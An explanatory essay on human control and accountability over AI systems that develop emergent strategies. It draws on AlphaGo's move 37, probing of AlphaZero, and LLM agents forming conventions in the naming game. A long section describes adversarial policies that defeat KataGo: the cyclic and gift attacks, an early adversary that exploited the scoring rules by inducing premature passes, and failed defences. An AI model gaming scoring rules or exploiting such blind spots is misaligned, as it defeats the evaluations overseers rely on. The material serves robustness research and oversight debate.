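# Human control and accountability when AI systems devise their own strategies

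## AlphaGo's unexpected move, and what control and accountability mean

An emergent strategy is a strategy that an artificial intelligence (AI) system develops through learning, search or interaction with other systems, without any person specifying it. The people who build such a system choose its goal and learning method but not its strategy, and often they cannot explain afterwards why the system used it rather than another. This makes control difficult, because it is hard to set limits on behaviour that nobody can foresee. It also makes accountability difficult, because somebody may have to answer for a decision that nobody can explain. Both problems have become policy disputes in defence and air traffic management, where people disagree about whether to limit such systems now.

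The best-known example is from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player who surrounds the other's stones removes them, and whoever controls the larger area at the end wins. Programs had beaten the best human chess players two decades earlier, but they had not yet beaten the best Go players, and many researchers expected that to take another ten years.

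### Move 37

AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March. In the second game, on 10 March, it played black, and on move 37 it made a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players usually make it on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. Playing it one line higher is conventionally thought to give the opponent too much territory along the side.

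In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson collects reactions from a documentary about the match. One commentator called the move "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and was a judge at this match, said that people never play the move, because it is bad, though they could not say why. Some observers took it for a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played the move. In a popular version of the story, which The Conversation printed that month, he left the room for 15 minutes to recover his composure. Metz (2016), in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go*, reported instead that Lee came back and then spent nearly 15 minutes at the board working out a reply.

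After the match, Google said that, according to DeepMind's data, the chance of a human playing move 37 was 1 in 10,000. That figure measures how rare the move is among people, not how good it is. Google gave the same figure for the move with which Lee won the fourth game.

There is a fairly strong case that move 37 was good, which is a separate question from whether it won the game. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, pointed out that it made sense of two earlier odd moves, 15 and 29, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in that area. Fan Hui came round to a similar view and said that the stone made all the earlier ones work together. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a later Go program, KataGo, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played on the same point.

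The case that the move decided the game is weaker. Simpson treats it as the crucial move. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an analysis published at the University at Buffalo, cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. It attributes his defeat at move 211 partly to the clock, because he had to play the last quarter of the game in one-minute periods. AlphaGo's own evaluation favoured AlphaGo throughout that phase. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the American Go E-Journal that the program had rated its position as winning from the midpoint of the game, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. The analysis also asks who, apart from AlphaGo, could now check whether the human commentators were right.

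Lee lost the third game and with it the match, but the players still completed all five games. In the fourth, Lee found his brilliant move 78, AlphaGo answered with a mistake, and Lee won. AlphaGo won the fifth after 280 moves, for a final score of 4–1. Writing after that game in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016), the head of the company that built AlphaGo, could not tell whether an early move that looked like a mistake was actually a creative and effective new one. His uncertainty matters more for control than the score does.

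### How the program found the move

A position in Go offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program that checked every line of play would have to examine about 250^150 sequences, a number of about 360 digits. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo avoided this. It examined few moves in each position and evaluated positions without playing them out in full. Each of these shortcuts needed its own neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that training tunes until the network's outputs fit the examples.

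The policy network narrows the choice of moves. DeepMind took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong human players on an online server, set the first million aside for testing and trained the network on the rest. The network was trained to predict the human player's move in each position, and it did so correctly 57% of the time on positions outside its training data. The paper rounds the total to 30 million positions, and some later accounts wrongly describe these as games. Simpson writes of 30 million human games, nearly two hundred times the actual number.

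DeepMind then copied the policy network and improved the copy by self-play, in which a program trains by playing against copies of itself. Over one day the network played 10,000 batches of 128 games against randomly chosen earlier versions. It received a score only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each batch the training algorithm made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had learned only by imitation.

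The value network predicts who will win from a given position. Its training data also came from self-play and consisted of 30 million positions, each from a different game. When training had used many positions from the same game, they were so similar that the network merely memorised the results. In each new game, the imitative network played the opening moves, the computer made one random legal move, and the stronger network played the rest. The position just after the random move was paired with the game's result to form a training example. This bears on move 37 because the value network learned to judge positions that no sensible player would have reached.

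*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a later paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that the version that beat Lee resembled the published one in most respects. But it used larger networks, and its value network learned from fast games that the full program played against itself.

During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position and keeps statistics on each. It ran many simulations per turn, and each went through these steps:

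1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each point (by the rule below) until the simulation reaches a position that the tree does not yet cover.
2. Ask the policy network how likely a human would be to play each legal move there, and store the answers.
3. Evaluate the position twice, once with the value network and once by playing the game out quickly with a much cruder move-picker, and average the two results.
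4. Carry that evaluation back up the path, and update the average value and the visit count of every move on it.

When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move its search had visited most often. This rule is less sensitive to an outlying evaluation than choosing the move with the highest average evaluation.

The rule in the first step determines which moves get attention. In each position the search follows the move with the highest value of

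Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to that move)

Here Q is the average evaluation of all simulations that have gone through the move, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) through 0 (even game) to +1 (certain win). P is the policy network's estimate of the probability that a human expert would play the move. "Total visits" counts all simulations that have passed through the position, and "visits to that move" counts those that took this move. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and it was 5 against Fan Hui. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that look human and that few simulations have tried, and it shrinks as visits to the move accumulate.

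This example uses invented numbers to show how a move with a tiny P can still win. Suppose the search has visited a position 10,000 times, so the square root is 100, and compare two moves. The remaining visits went to other moves, which are left out of the example.

| | Rare move | Favoured move |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Visits so far | 0 | 4,999 |
| Bonus | 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05 | 5 × 0.5 × 100 / 5,000 = 0.05 |

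The bonuses are equal, although the policy network rated one move 5,000 times more likely than the other, so the choice now depends on estimated value. A move with no visits has no average value, so the programmers must assume one. In AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, the starting value is 0. The 2016 paper sets the visit counts and running totals to zero at the start but does not state the resulting average, so the illustration assumes it is also 0.

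If the favoured move has a Q of −0.04, its score is 0.01 and the rare move's is 0.05, so the search tries the rare move. If the first evaluation is +0.10, the rare move's bonus halves to 0.025, but its score rises to 0.125, and the search returns to it. As long as later evaluations stay near +0.10, the move keeps collecting visits, and after about 5,000 of them it will have overtaken the favoured move. By then its bonus has fallen to roughly 0.00001, so its score comes almost entirely from its value. If the first evaluation had been −0.30, the search would have dropped the move after that one evaluation.

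Because of the starting value, the search may also take a long time to visit a rare move for the first time. If the favoured move had a Q of +0.20, the rare one would need a bonus above 0.20 to be visited, and with these settings the bonus would reach that level only after more than 160,000 visits to the position.

This gives a reasonable reading of move 37. Silver and colleagues took P from the imitative network because it worked better in the search than the stronger self-play network, presumably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. P therefore estimates how likely a human would be to play a move, and the published figure of 1 in 10,000 is most naturally read as a value of P. With P that small, the bonus could have led the search to visit the move once, but not thousands of times. The later visits must have come from the evaluations, which were based on self-play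 and simulated games. The network trained on human play supplied the candidate moves and gave this one a low probability, but AlphaGo's estimates of who would win outweighed that.

DeepMind could produce this kind of partial explanation for any move. The 2016 paper shows all these statistics for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui: the value of each candidate, its probability under the policy network, its share of the visits, and the line of play that the program expected. The statistics don't explain why the value network rated one position above another. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an evaluation function that programmers had written by hand, and they could point to the part that made the difference. AlphaGo's evaluation came from training and consists of a great many weights that have no individual meaning to a reader.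 *Opacity* is the condition in which people cannot say why a system chose one action over another. AlphaGo shows that opacity comes in degrees, because DeepMind's engineers could trace a choice to a number but could not explain why the network had produced that number.

### AlphaGo Zero and the choices that people kept

In 2017 DeepMind reported on a version that had learned without any human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and random play. It used one network for both jobs, with move probabilities p and a predicted result v as its outputs, and it dropped the quick play-outs. In each position of a self-play game it ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, and turned the visit counts into a second set of move probabilities, π. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually better than p. At the end of the game came the actual result z, +1 or −1. Training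 then adjusted the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one. The second pulls the network's first impression of a position towards what the search concluded after looking ahead. A better network makes for a better search, which makes for better training data, and so on around the loop.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. (A separate run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games; accounts sometimes confuse the two runs.) During training, it rediscovered corner sequences that professionals have long used, and came to favor variations that nobody had known. It learned the "ladder", a simple chase that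 can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn it early.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did (54% against 49% on one set of games), but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within the first day. They suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy different in kind from human play. The result at least shows that a program can play less like human experts and still be stronger, so a supervisor who judges such a program by whether its moves look right is using a poor test.

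An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post describes all this as knowledge creation without a human in the loop. For the individual moves that is fair: the training ran without intervention. People had nevertheless settled a good deal before it began, and most of it is in the paper:

- the rules, including which moves are legal, how to score a finished game, and a cut-off at 722 moves;
- the objective, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss;
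- the design of the network, which matches the grid of the board, and the knowledge that a rotated or mirrored position is worth the same;
- the amount of search per move, and the random noise that makes the program try unlikely moves;
- the test for progress, under which a new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games;
- the computing power, and when to stop.

AlphaGo's objective affected its style of play. A win by half a point and a win by fifty both earn +1, so, as Simpson explains, AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of a marginal victory over an 89% chance of a substantial one. Human players tend to want a large margin, partly because they enjoy it and partly because a big lead suggests that the win is safe. Moves that give up territory for a slightly surer win therefore look like blunders to them. Simpson thinks this contributed to AlphaGo's surprising moves,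 which is plausible, though nobody has shown that it accounts for move 37 in particular. DeepMind could have rewarded the margin instead, which would have produced a different style of play. That choice matters little in Go, but where the outcome is harder to specify than "win" or "lose", the person who writes the objective is making the biggest decision in the whole system, possibly without noticing.

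### Unforeseen means, conventions and goals that nobody set

Commentary on move 37 often runs together three things that call for different remedies.

Move 37 was an *unforeseen means to a set goal*. AlphaGo was playing to win, as DeepMind intended, and only its method was a surprise. In a board game this is harmless, because the rules define every legal move and no legal move can hurt anyone. The essay in The Conversation applies the same pattern to the stock market. A trading program told to maximise returns will rediscover known ways of doing so and find some unknown ones, and a number of the effective ways are illegal price manipulation. The programmer may be unable to forbid a method that no human trader has thought of yet. The program is still pursuing the goal its owner set, but the owner left out the limits that the rules of Go had supplied for DeepMind.

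A *convention* is a shared pattern of behaviour that each member of a group follows because the others do. For example, neither side of the road is better for driving, but a driver who switches alone is in danger. Conventions can also form in a multi-agent system, where several AI agents act in one environment and respond to one another. The *Jerusalem Post* article describes a hypothetical future in which drones and traffic-management software settle into shared patterns that no human designed. It sets AlphaGo Zero beside Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as if one were a scaled-up version of the other. The comparison is loose because AlphaGo Zero's copies were opponents under a fixed scoring rule, and its corner sequences had to help win games, while a convention may persist only because everyone already follows it. A convention also has no single author, so an engineer who inspects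 one agent may find nothing unusual and has to test the group.

The third possibility is a *goal nobody set*, meaning that the system pursues an end its designers neither gave it nor implied. Nothing in AlphaGo's record suggests this. It would be evidence of such a goal if a program knowingly and repeatedly reduced its chances of winning for the sake of something else, but AlphaGo's moves looked odd because it gave up everything else to improve those chances. Using move 37 to argue that machines have purposes of their own therefore requires a further step, and evidence for that step.

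In practice, a single strange action can look from the outside like any of the three, or like a plain error. The experts in Seoul considered whether the same move was a glitch or brilliant. Even very strong programs can make errors, and researchers later found faults in superhuman Go programs that a competent amateur could exploit. Someone deciding whether to allow an action usually needs to know which case it is before anyone can tell.

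### Control, accountability and the loop

*Control* over a system means that people can set its goals, keep it within limits, and stop or change what it does in time to make a difference. People exercise some of this control through the system's design, before it runs, and some while it runs. DeepMind had nearly complete control over AlphaGo before it ran, but gave up control during each game.

The usual terms for the second kind describe a person's position relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Simpson defines them for weapons, but they also apply to other systems. A human is *in the loop* if the system needs explicit human approval before each action. A human is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or change the action. A human is *off the loop* if the system acts and nobody can approve, stop or change its actions. The standard example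 of the last is an autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated.

A person placed all of AlphaGo's stones during the match, but he had no say in where they went. He was Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, and the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* records that he transferred the moves between the program and the board. By the definitions above, he was off the loop. Someone who always passes a system's output on only delays the action. A person's position in relation to the loop depends on whether they have the authority to refuse an action, and enough time and understanding to use that authority.

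Suppose Huang had held a veto. The commentators' reactions suggest that a competent human in that position would have rejected move 37. Simpson similarly says that the observers would probably have rejected the move even as a recommendation, and he bases a wider argument about military advice on this "unpredictable brilliance". The same veto might have caught AlphaGo's mistake after Lee's move 78. But the person holding it would have had to tell the two situations apart while the clock was running, and could not have relied on the program's own evaluation, because a faulty evaluation is one way such a mistake arises. A person who must approve a system's actions but cannot judge them will either remove much of the system's benefit by tending to refuse or let its errors through by tending to agree.

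Many authors therefore ask for more than a person on the loop. They call for *meaningful human control*, the requirement that people influence a system's actions enough to answer for them. They differ on how much influence is enough. Some require a person to understand and approve each action, while others accept well-chosen limits on where, when and for what purpose the system may run.

*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Someone can bear the consequences without being able to explain the decision. If AlphaGo had lost the match through some absurd move, DeepMind would have borne the consequences, in reputation and prize money, whether or not anyone there could explain the move. Opacity makes a decision harder to explain, but it threatens the duty to bear the consequences only if people hold that nobody can fairly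 bear them when nobody could foresee or explain the decision. If that is right, some harms caused by machines fall into a *responsibility gap*, meaning that no person can fairly be held responsible for them. People can also be held accountable for what they could not effectively control, as when an organisation puts a person on the loop, gives that person seconds to act, and blames them afterwards.

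Defence and airspace management are the disputed uses because software in both may have to act faster than people can follow, while many other systems respond to it and lives are at stake. Lee had a quarter of an hour to think about move 37, whereas a pilot or an air-defence crew may have a few seconds to react.

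## Experiments on superhuman game programs

Since AlphaGo's match in Seoul, some researchers have studied the internal workings of similar programs to see how much of their play people can learn to understand. Others have attacked such programs to see whether testing can show when they will fail. A supervisor who understands an emergent strategy can judge it case by case, while one who doesn't can still set sensible limits if tests have shown where the strategy fails. Games suit both kinds of experiment because nobody disputes the result of a game and a researcher can play the same program thousands of times.

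### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play and became stronger than any human at all three. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched its chess network for ideas that human players use. If the network contained no such ideas, any explanation of its moves in human terms would be made up afterwards.

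As a position passes through the network, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took a concept for which conventional chess programs already have a formula, such as king safety, and fitted a weighted sum of the activations, called a *probe*, to predict the formula's value. They did this for many concepts, at every stage of the network and at many points during training. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of sum to the plain description of the board that the network receives as input. If the activations gave the better prediction, the network had computed something related to the concept.

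Many human chess concepts appeared in AlphaZero during training, and in a recognisable order. Early on, the number and value of the pieces explained most of its evaluation of a position. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

This is good evidence that a program can reach human ideas without seeing a human game, but it only partly explains how AlphaZero plays. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe measures correlation, so it can't show that AlphaZero chose a move because of king safety. The human concepts also captured only part of AlphaZero's knowledge. And a probe can detect only concepts that researchers thought to test for, so it is poorly suited to explaining a move like AlphaGo's move 37.

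### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went after the part that probes miss. They wanted concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players do not, and they wanted to know whether people could learn them. They proceeded as follows:

1. *Pick revealing positions.* They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, and kept positions from its games where the two preferred different moves. Whatever decides such a position is probably something the program learned late.
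2. *Compare lines of play.* For each position they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and several that it rejected, and recorded the activations along each.
3. *Fit a concept vector.* They looked for a direction in the space of activations that separates the preferred line from the rejected ones.
4. *Test whether it can be taught to a machine.* They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others.
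5. *Test whether it is new.* They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games described the vector better than patterns from grandmasters' games.

Step 3 is a small optimisation problem. Write v for the concept vector, z⁺ₜ for the activations at move t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those of a rejected line. The task is to find the v with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that

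v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t.

Keeping the sum small forces most entries of v to zero, so that the vector represents one idea rather than a mixture. A vector of zeros satisfies the condition as printed, so a working version needs a margin between the two sides. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

The fourth step removed 97.6% of the candidates and the fifth removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 18 in every thousand. The evidence for novelty is indirect. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from grandmasters' games in 7,857, although the human positions were marginally more varied as raw input. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but it doesn't establish that a surviving candidate has never occurred to a grandmaster.

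In the human test, each grandmaster solved puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, then solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) names the players in its thanks as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but reports their scores anonymously.

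| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25% to 47%. (The journal article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16, the score the preprint implies, and not the printed 7 of 15.)

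One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakened Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. In one continuation, White could then sacrifice the queen and still stand better, but without the pawn move the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster had missed this idea and called it "clever" after seeing the analysis. The same player solved none of the first four puzzles from that concept, then two of four new ones.

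Scores rose on only eight of the 13 concepts that the study tested, stayed level on three and fell on two. In one puzzle after the study phase, a player rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because of a reply that seemed to let the opponent keep extra material, but AlphaZero's plan was to keep pushing the pawn even after that reply.

Schut and colleagues tested only four players and call their result a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, did not change for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The ordinary standard error for such results is at least 0.3, so they must have calculated theirs differently. Even at 0.3 the gain would be more than twice its error, but the 13 results came from the same four players and are not really independent. The new puzzles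 may also have been easier, though the researchers divided the puzzles at random.

The more serious gap is the lack of a comparison group for the grandmasters. For the machine student, the researchers checked that training on a concept's own positions worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They ran no such check on the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with grandmasters, who already look for such moves as part of their profession. However, the scoring may have missed some learning, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose something more familiar.

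The players also had a fixed amount of study time, because world-class players are busy, and the researchers suspect that more time would have brought deeper understanding. The result is still discouraging for human supervision, because some of the best players alive missed more than half of the new puzzles even after setting aside time to study AlphaZero's answers. The method also doesn't put concepts into words. A grandmaster who had learned a concept could recognise when to use it, but might be unable to give the kind of reason that an inquiry would require.

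### Human Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers a much larger but less controlled sample. Strong programs built on the same principles became freely available in 2017, and players began to train with them.

*Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed expert play, summarises the main findings. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of individual moves was roughly stable until early 2017, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones. Shin and colleagues used military service in South Korea as a natural experiment. Go players in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to a general trend in the game.

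It is harder to say whether the players understood more, because a player can improve by memorising a program's openings without knowing why they work. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, and suggests copying as a possible explanation. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and colleagues also found much more innovation in the openings of 2018 to 2021. This could mean that players had grasped new principles or were copying new moves.

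*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) presents a measure of "tension" in a position, based on how much small changes to the board alter a program's forecast of who will own each point. Such a measure could help distinguish players who have memorised good moves from players who can handle difficult positions.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

All these studies are about what humans can learn from an expert program. In 2022 another group of researchers began looking for situations in which a superhuman Go program plays worse than a beginner.

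They used an *adversarial policy*, a strategy trained to make one particular program fail, not to play well in general. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo as the victim. KataGo is an open-source program that learns by self-play in the manner of AlphaZero, and it was then the strongest that anyone could download. The researchers replaced self-play with what they call victim-play:

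- The adversary plays game after game against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
- When it looks ahead, it asks KataGo's network what KataGo would reply, where an ordinary program would assume an opponent like itself.
- It starts from random weights and would lose every game to the full program, so it meets early, weak versions of KataGo first. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions, and then to versions that search more.

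The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game at a point where the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained again, which produced the *cyclic attack*.

In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as at least one point next to it is empty. The adversary places a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures the whole ring. The loss is usually too large to recover from.

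The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. KataGo was searching 4,096 visits (simulated continuations) per move, which the researchers estimated made it much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. However, the adversary loses to human amateurs.

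One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and once won after giving it nine free stones, a handicap that would normally make the game hopeless for him. Other people have repeated the attack against KataGo and several other leading programs.

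### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

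Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two more ambitious ones. They expected Go to be a favourable case, since the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only place stones, and a human can explain the cyclic attack to a novice. The three defences were:

- *Training on known attacks.* This is KataGo's own repair, which by 2024 had been running for over a year and covered many more positions.
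- *An arms race.* The researchers trained a defender against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against that defender, and repeated the process for nine rounds.
- *A different kind of network.* KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. The researchers therefore trained a Go program on a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly.

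They then trained new adversaries against each defender. The last column compares the computing power used to train the adversary, including the earlier network it started from, with that used to train the defender.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
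| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Arms race, final defender | cyclic, last adversary of the race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Arms race, final defender | cyclic, last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Arms race, final defender | cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
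| Transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is high because the transformer had a short training run and the attacker's total includes the compute used to train the original adversary. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

The "gift" attack was new. In it, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. Nearly all the other successful attacks were variations on the ring, which changed its size or the shape of the small group inside it in ways a human defender would barely notice. The final defender of the arms race had learned to beat every earlier adversary, but it still lost to the next variation.

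The defences gave some protection. The newly trained adversary won 81% of games against the arms-race defender at 512 visits, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 visits. The first attack had won 97% at 4,096 visits, and no later attack matched that. The arms race also weakened the program's ordinary play, and the hardened version lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo of 2022.

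Because the transformer was beaten too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spots. It won't learn to defend a ring, for example, if its copies don't know how to attack one. Self-play also led AlphaGo Zero to openings no human had tried, so new strengths and hidden weaknesses may well have a common source. Self-play has not been confirmed as the cause of the weakness, since nobody has yet trained a comparable program by another method and shown it to be safe from the attack.

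*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes another candidate, a hybrid of the two network designs. According to Tseng and colleagues, it resisted a set of cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional network but was still vulnerable. They think a complete defence may be possible with a far larger and more varied collection of attacks, training against a population of different opponents, or a program that keeps changing while attackers study it. As of the May 2024 KataGo network, the newest they attacked, defending against new attacks remained an unsolved problem, although defending against a known one took few resources.

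### How far the result reaches

KataGo's superhuman play on average did not make it safe in the worst case. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with it since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did. A long record without accidents is therefore weak evidence about situations that normal use seldom produces. Passing a test is stronger evidence, but only about the attacks in the test, as the arms race showed. Formal verification is meant to cover untested attacks as well, by trying to prove that a system can never break a given rule.

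It is debatable how much of this applies to other systems. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think most real applications would be harder to protect, because they are less well defined than a board game.

The attackers also had extensive access to KataGo. They did not see its weights, but they could run its network on any position as often as they liked, and the network stayed unchanged. An enemy would struggle to do that with a secret military system, or with one whose owner updates it every week. Without such access the automated attack did poorly, winning 6.1% of games against one program it had not trained on and 3.5% against another. But secrecy gives less protection once a person understands the trick. Pelrine beat a bot whose network he could not query, and other players have beaten closed commercial programs with the same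 idea.

Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, asked to take over some decisions, would reliably do much better. None of the programs they tested met this standard, since an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time. A human with a veto would have helped here, but in Seoul the same veto would probably have blocked AlphaGo's best move. The standard also assumes that an all-knowing observer picks the moment for the person to step in, whereas a real supervisor has to find that moment alone. The program's own estimate would not have helped. In a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, and it often collapsed only one move before the ring of stones was captured.

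## Laboratory experiments with groups of agents that form their own conventions

Researchers found KataGo's weakness by testing the program against a single opponent. Such tests can miss patterns that appear only when many agents interact. Most experiments on groups of agents also use games, but much simpler ones than Go.

### The naming game

In the naming game, a group has to agree on a name for something, but its members meet only in pairs and none of them sees the whole group. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes the classical version. Each agent starts with an empty list of names. In each encounter, a randomly chosen speaker says a name from its list to a randomly chosen listener, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it to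 its list.

Here is an invented run with four agents, A to D. The last four columns give their lists after each encounter.

| Encounter | Name spoken | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A to B | Q (invented) | Q | Q | – | – |
| 2. C to D | M (invented) | Q | Q | M | M |
| 3. A to C | Q | Q | Q | M, Q | M |
| 4. C to B | Q (picked at random) | Q | Q | Q | M |
| 5. B to D | Q | Q | Q | Q | M, Q |
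| 6. D to A | Q (picked at random) | Q | Q | Q | Q |

After six encounters, Q is a lasting convention because no agent has any other name left on its list. If C had picked M in the fourth encounter, B would have added M to its list, and either name could still have become the convention. The rules always push the agents towards agreement, but chance determines which name they agree on.

In larger groups, agents first collect many names, then pairs begin to agree, and finally one name quickly replaces the rest. The number of encounters needed to reach agreement grows roughly as N^(3/2) for a group of N agents, so a group four times as large needs about eight times as many.

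### Language models in the naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced these simple rules with large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025. A standard group had 24 agents, each a copy of the same model with its own memory. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

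Before each choice, the model received a prompt containing the rules, its last five encounters and its score over them. The prompt included instructions to maximise its own points and described a game with one partner, without mentioning a group. The group received no reward for agreeing. The researchers shuffled the order of the letters for every agent at every encounter, so the agents could not coordinate by picking whichever came first.

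The experiments used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three of Meta's Llama models (Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, each with about 70 billion weights). Groups of agents running the same model settled on a single letter with all four models, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so by the fifteenth round of play across the population. With Llama 3, the result also held with 200 agents and with all 26 letters to choose from.

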